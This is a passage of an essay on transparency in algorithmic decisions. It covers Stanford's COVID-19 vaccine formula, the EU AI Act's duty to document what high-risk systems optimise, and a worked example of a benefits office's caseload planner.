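Hospitals may still have reason to use an algorithm rather than rely on human judgement. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and colleagues argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that discrimination can be easier to detect in an algorithm's decisions than in a person's. Nobody can inspect a manager's reasons for turning down an applicant, and the manager may not know them. An algorithm needs a stated outcome to predict and a definite set of inputs. If the law requires organisations to keep records of these, an investigator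 can examine each choice and rerun the system with one of them changed, whereas a committee can't repeat its decision with only the candidate's sex changed.

Diane Coyle and Adrian Weller argue in *"Explaining" Machine Learning Reveals Policy Challenges* (2020) that public policies often have conflicting aims, and that politicians leave the balance between them vague so that people with different priorities can agree. A machine-learning system needs an explicit objective, so somebody has to state the trade-off. Stating it opens it to debate but can also break up a useful compromise. Boston's school committee agreed unanimously on general aims, but that agreement broke down once each school had an actual starting time.

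The Stanford case supports this argument more than it first appears to. Within days of the protest, outsiders with a copy of the slide could identify the formula's flaws. Ziad Obermeyer, who had led the study of healthcare costs as a proxy for illness, told GovTech that the formula put too much weight on who would become seriously ill and too little on who would be infected. Andrew Beam, an epidemiologist at Harvard, suggested asking staff for their job, age and level of training, running the formula, and counting the residents selected, which would have taken an afternoon. Karen Hao, who reported on the formula for MIT Technology Review, told Marketplace that it was not very complex.

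No one could have criticised the hospital's next steps so precisely. On the Friday evening it gave out vaccine first come, first served until it ran out. One surgery chair, disturbed by the list, asked any colleague with a place to give it to a resident. Then the hospital asked department heads to name the people at highest risk. By using judgement, people corrected the error quickly, and more than 600 residents and fellows had received the vaccine by Monday night. But a resident's chances had come to depend on having a sympathetic department head, and a head who favoured friends would have left no formula for anyone to check.

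The formula was open to challenge only because somebody obtained the slide and because 1,300 organised, articulate doctors worked at the hospital. Stanford had declined to explain it. A written criterion that stays in a committee's files has the authority of a calculation without the openness that Kleinberg and colleagues had in mind. Their argument works when the people affected, or an auditor acting for them, can see the criterion and its results by group while there is still time to change it. Where publication would help people cheat, as the tax authority fears with audits, the auditor has to do more of the checking.

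The criterion can also be a simple rule rather than a formula. UCSF's rule, that everyone working in certain areas belongs to the same group, is one sentence long, and a cleaner can tell whether it has been followed. Two days before Stanford's protest, Byington (2020) sent University of California health leaders a written framework for all the university's campuses, *Framework for Health Care Worker Vaccine Distribution Prioritization*. A broad category treats unequal risks as equal, and somebody still has to draw its boundary, but people can argue about that boundary without first working out what 0.6 of a point means.

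Stanford's revised plan moved in this direction by setting three levels of exposure according to where people worked. The chief residents also gained a say in hospital committees, and the hospital launched a public dashboard that measured progress by doses, deliveries and people vaccinated. But a resident missing from a department's list would still have had to ask the department head why.

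## The EU AI Act: a duty to record what a system is designed to optimise

Outsiders could analyse Stanford's formula only because somebody had obtained a slide describing it. European law will require a written account of such design choices for some AI systems before anyone uses them. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, and most of its duties concern systems classed as high-risk. It divides those duties between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A council that buys planning software is a deployer, and one that builds its own is both provider and deployer.

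The provider must write technical documentation before putting a high-risk system on the market and keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents, which include the system's general logic, the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, and "what the system is designed to optimise for". The provider must also describe "the relevance of the different parameters", which for a planner would cover the weights.

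This wording names the success criterion. The required description of the data covers much of the information available to the system, and "expected output" covers the actions it can recommend. But the wording doesn't require the provider to record which options the designers left out, how far ahead the system looks, or who made each choice. The annex mentions trade-offs, but only those involved in meeting the Act's own technical requirements, such as accuracy and cybersecurity. The provider would have to record a trade-off between speed and need only if it regarded that trade-off as one of the "key design choices".

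Smaller companies may provide a simplified version of this information. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, extends that option to firms somewhat above the usual size limit for small and medium-sized businesses. The Commission has to draw up a form for the simplified version, which will determine how much these companies must say about the objective.

### Who writes each document, and who can read it

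The technical documentation is one of several connected records.

| Document | Who writes it | Who can read it | What it contains about the system's aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Provider | Supervisory authorities | What the system optimises, and why |
| Risk management file, part of the above | Provider | Supervisory authorities | Foreseeable harms and the measures against them |
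| Instructions for use | Provider | Deployer, and usually the public | Intended purpose, limits, accuracy and how staff should supervise the system |
| Fundamental-rights impact assessment | Deployer | Supervisory authority, with a public summary from public bodies | Who may be affected and how they might be harmed |
| Entry in the EU database | Provider, and public bodies that use the system | Usually anyone | Intended purpose and basic logic |

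These records should inform one another. If a provider writes that its planner maximises the number of claims decided, it should consider in its risk management who will wait longer as a result. It should then warn the deployer in the instructions, which the deployer has to use in its own assessment. The European Union's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires public bodies and private companies that provide public services to carry out that assessment before they start using most kinds of high-risk system.

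The Act's list of what the instructions must contain does not include the objective, so a provider could tell a benefits office that its planner "supports timely decisions", give accuracy figures, and leave the objective's formula in a file that only the authorities can request. The Act also requires human oversight by people who understand the system's limits and can override it, but a supervisor could move one claim up the list without learning that the planner puts quick claims first.

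The Act gives affected people some rights, but not the right to read the technical documentation. The deployer must tell them that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. After a decision that seriously affects them, they can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This helps someone whose claim was refused, but a person whose claim is still at the bottom of the list may have no decision to ask about. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the supervisory authority, but would usually have to do so without seeing the system's objective.

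Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can see more. Since the 2026 amendment, they request documents through the supervisory authority, which must obtain them from the provider or deployer if necessary. These bodies keep any powers they have under other laws to ask a company directly.

### Which planning uses are high-risk

A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or because its intended purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act. Annex III covers only certain uses within eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. The European Commission gives examples on its pages *Essential Services* and *Employment*.

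| Planning use | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Ranking applicants for particular social housing units | Yes |
| Dividing limited home-care hours among people entitled to them | Yes |
| Recommending where to send crews during a wildfire | Yes |
| Giving shifts to workers according to punctuality and ratings | Yes |
| Choosing which office or official handles a benefits claim | No |
| Matching staff to available desks | No |
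| Suggesting flights and hotels for business trips | No, if employees can book something else |

Having a person make the decision does not take a system off the high-risk list. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that human involvement cannot change what a system is for. It can matter only as evidence that the system's task is minor, such as preparing material for somebody else's assessment. The guidelines also treat linked components as one system if their combined output influences a decision about a person. A company therefore cannot avoid the duties by splitting prediction and ranking into separate programs, and the same applies to cooperating AI agents.

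Several systems like those described earlier would probably fall outside the list. Boston's software set school hours, whereas the education entries cover admissions, assessment and the monitoring of students. The council's homelessness planner ranks programmes, not people. Under the Act's preamble, systems for tax authorities' administrative work should not count as law enforcement, so software that selects returns for audit would probably fall outside the list too. A sepsis planner, however, could be high-risk as a medical device.

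Stanford's points formula might not be an AI system under the Act, because the preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. But a planner can be covered without using machine learning. In 2026 the European Union added codes for the bodies that certify AI, including one for systems "based on search and optimisation".

The Act exempts software sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes it, so no European authority could demand the Annex IV file for a targeting system. The exemption would no longer apply if a police force used the same software for civilian work.

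Language-model agents are harder to classify because the provider defines the intended purpose and may not have considered benefits claims. An office that sets up a general-purpose agent to rank claims can itself become the provider of a high-risk system, and would then have to write the technical documentation. The original provider must normally help by supplying documents, information about known limitations and access for testing. Under the 2026 amendment, it is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

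Developers of general-purpose models have had a similar duty since August 2025. They must document what a model is designed to optimise for and give that record to the authorities on request. They do not have to include it in the separate information they must give to companies building on the model.

### When the duties begin

None of the high-risk duties applied by early December 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and the amendment that resulted entered into force on 27 July 2026. The European Union set these dates:

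- 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list, such as those that rank benefits claims.
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of product safety law, such as those in medical devices.
- 2 August 2030 for older systems intended for use by public authorities.

An "older" design is one that was first sold or used before the duties began. If a company sells its first claims planner to a public office in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to other public offices without having to comply until August 2030. There is no deadline for designs sold to private customers. A significant change to the design makes the duties apply sooner, so a company that replaces a poor objective might have to complete its paperwork earlier than a competitor that keeps one.

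The delay happened mainly because technical standards were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding duty, so the committees writing the standards will influence how much detail about an objective is enough.

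### A benefits office's caseload planner

A hypothetical office has four caseworkers, who together work 160 hours a week. It has 200 quick claims waiting, which take half an hour each, and 40 slow ones, which take three hours each. The slow claims come mostly from people with irregular work or no fixed address. Of the claimants with no other income, 40 have quick claims and 30 have slow ones.

If the planner maximises the number of claims decided, it schedules all the quick ones first. They take 100 hours, which leaves 60 hours for 20 slow claims and brings the total to 220 decisions. If it picks those 20 without regard to income, about half of the 30 people with slow claims and no other income are still waiting at the end of the week.

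If it instead puts everyone without income first, those 70 claims take 110 hours, which leaves 50 hours for 100 more quick claims. The office makes only 170 decisions, but nobody without income is left waiting. The horizon also matters. If 320 new quick claims arrived every week, they would fill all 160 hours, and a planner that counted only decisions would never reach the slow claims.

This planner is high-risk because the European Commission counts systems as high-risk if they prioritise applications for income support when an office has limited capacity. It would not be high-risk if it only sent each file to the right office. If it gave the slow claims to the caseworkers with the best completion records, it could be high-risk for a different reason. The Commission gives a similar example of a law firm that allocates work according to its lawyers' behaviour.

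The next table compares two ways of completing the required entry for the version that maximises decisions.

| Required information | Adequate entry | Empty entry |
|---|---|---|
| What the system optimises | The number of claims decided each week. The length of a claimant's wait does not count. | Efficient, fair and timely processing. |
| Relevance of the parameters | Expected handling time almost entirely determines the order. The date of the claim breaks ties. | Each factor contributes according to its importance. |
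| Rationale and assumptions | The ministry publishes weekly totals, so our customers asked for this measure. We assumed that slow claims are no more urgent than quick ones. | The design follows best practice. |
| Groups of people affected | In a test week, about 15 of the 70 claimants with no other income received no decision. | The same rules apply to all claimants. |
| Expected output | A list of claims in order. The planner cannot recommend an interim payment, overtime or a call about a missing document. | Recommendations that support caseworkers. |

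The empty entry has something under every heading, and none of it is plainly false. An inspector could reject it as too vague but might never see it, because the provider checks its own compliance for most systems on the list, including this one. According to the European Union, biometric systems are the only ones on the list that currently involve an outside certification body.

The adequate entry also lists what the planner cannot recommend, which the annex does not strictly require. An officer who read that line might ask why the planner could not recommend interim payments, which could help the claimants who wait longest, whichever order the office chose.

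Nobody can report the results of the test week until somebody runs it. The form in this example would have to ask about other income. The office might need data it does not normally hold to find out whether the order also disadvantages an ethnic group, as researchers who studied American tax audits found. The 2026 amendment allows deployers as well as providers to process such sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect bias, but it does not require deployers to check for bias.

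### When the vendor has already chosen

The Act's rules largely presuppose that the provider writes the specification. The provider defines a system's intended purpose, and the benefits office receives instructions for a product whose objective is already set. If 50 offices buy the planner and keep its default settings, one company's product team has decided the order of claims in all 50.

Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger described this problem in *Procurement as Policy* (2019), before the Act existed. They argued that American agencies buy machine-learning systems much as they buy other goods, although the systems contain decisions that would normally count as policy. An agency that changed its priorities by regulation would usually have to publish a proposal, hear objections and give reasons. When an agency makes the same change by buying software, officials may do none of this, and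 may not realise that there is a choice to make. Mulligan and Bamberger wanted agencies to treat such design choices as policy decisions, with expert advice, public input and recorded reasons. They also wanted systems built so that the officials using them could question the results.

Later interviews suggest that purchasing rules often give city staff little chance to do this. Nari Johnson, Elise Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025) and found that long-established purchasing practices help determine which AI a city acquires and who has power over it. Some tools never go through a full tender, because they are cheap or free, or because a vendor adds them to software the city already has. A city that reviews AI only when it issues a tender will miss those tools. The interviews show how this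 happens, but 19 people are too few to establish how common it is across the country.

The benefits office could also use its contract to require the vendor to hand over the Annex IV entry, show results under several objectives, and let the office set the weights. Letting the office set the weights needs planning, because a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. An office might therefore leave a bad default alone to avoid the paperwork. The vendor can prevent this by documenting adjustable weights from the start, since the annex has a place for changes the provider has planned in advance.

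### Other ways of keeping a record

American federal agencies work under two memoranda that the White House budget office issued in April 2025, one on using AI and one on buying it. The memorandum on use covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems, assess their purpose, expected benefits and likely effects, and offer human review and appeals where appropriate. The purchasing memorandum mainly covers matters such as data rights, performance and dependence on a single vendor. Asking for a system's purpose is less demanding than asking what it optimises, because a purpose such as "faster decisions for claimants" could describe either version of the caseload planner. However, an appeal helps a claimant more directly than a technical file in an authority's archive.

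The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard does more to inform the public. It requires central government departments to publish records of tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. In the template, departments explain why they use the tool, what alternatives they considered, how staff use the results and how people can appeal. The question about alternatives, which Annex IV lacks, gives departments a place to mention options they rejected. But the requirement is government policy rather than statute, it does not bind local councils, and departments can withhold sensitive details.

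Reward Reports, which Gilbert and colleagues proposed in 2022, come closest to recording the whole specification. Their template distinguishes the measures a system optimises from those its operators only monitor. The benefits office could optimise the number of decisions it makes each week while monitoring the longest wait, and state in advance that a wait of more than 30 days would trigger a review of the objective. The report also includes a log of changes, which at CarCorp would have shown that "a good lead" had come to mean a credit score above 500. Reward Reports are voluntary, while the EU's technical documentation is mandatory and must also describe changes over a system's lifetime, though few people are allowed to read it.

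### Whether a record opens a choice to challenge

The main objection to all these documents is that recording a choice doesn't give anyone the power to change it. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in 2018 that transparency can achieve little when the people who receive the information cannot act on it. The British liver scheme supports their argument, because the five-year limit stayed even after a patient group had explained the likely harm. A completed file could even make a challenge harder, if an office can answer a complaint by saying it met every documentation requirement.

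Defenders of documentation can reply that critics need something definite to challenge, as Stanford's critics had once they saw the slide. A dated record also makes it harder for an organisation to claim later that it did not know. If the vendor's file records that 15 people without income were left waiting, the benefits office's managers can no longer say they were surprised and blame the algorithm. A record of reasons is also the most likely place to find out whether an omission was careless or deliberate.

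The reply is convincing when the reader of the record has some power to act on it. An equality body that obtained the planner's file could find that slow claims come disproportionately from disabled people and bring a case under discrimination law. A supervisory authority can order changes if a system breaks the Act's rules or endangers fundamental rights. Neither has a general power to tell an office to prefer 170 decisions to 220. That is a political choice. The people best placed to contest it, such as claimants, welfare advisers and elected councillors, are not entitled to read the technical file.

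The office could publish the objective itself, which in this case would take one sentence. Keeping it secret would protect very little, because a claimant with irregular work cannot turn a three-hour claim into a half-hour one by knowing the rule.
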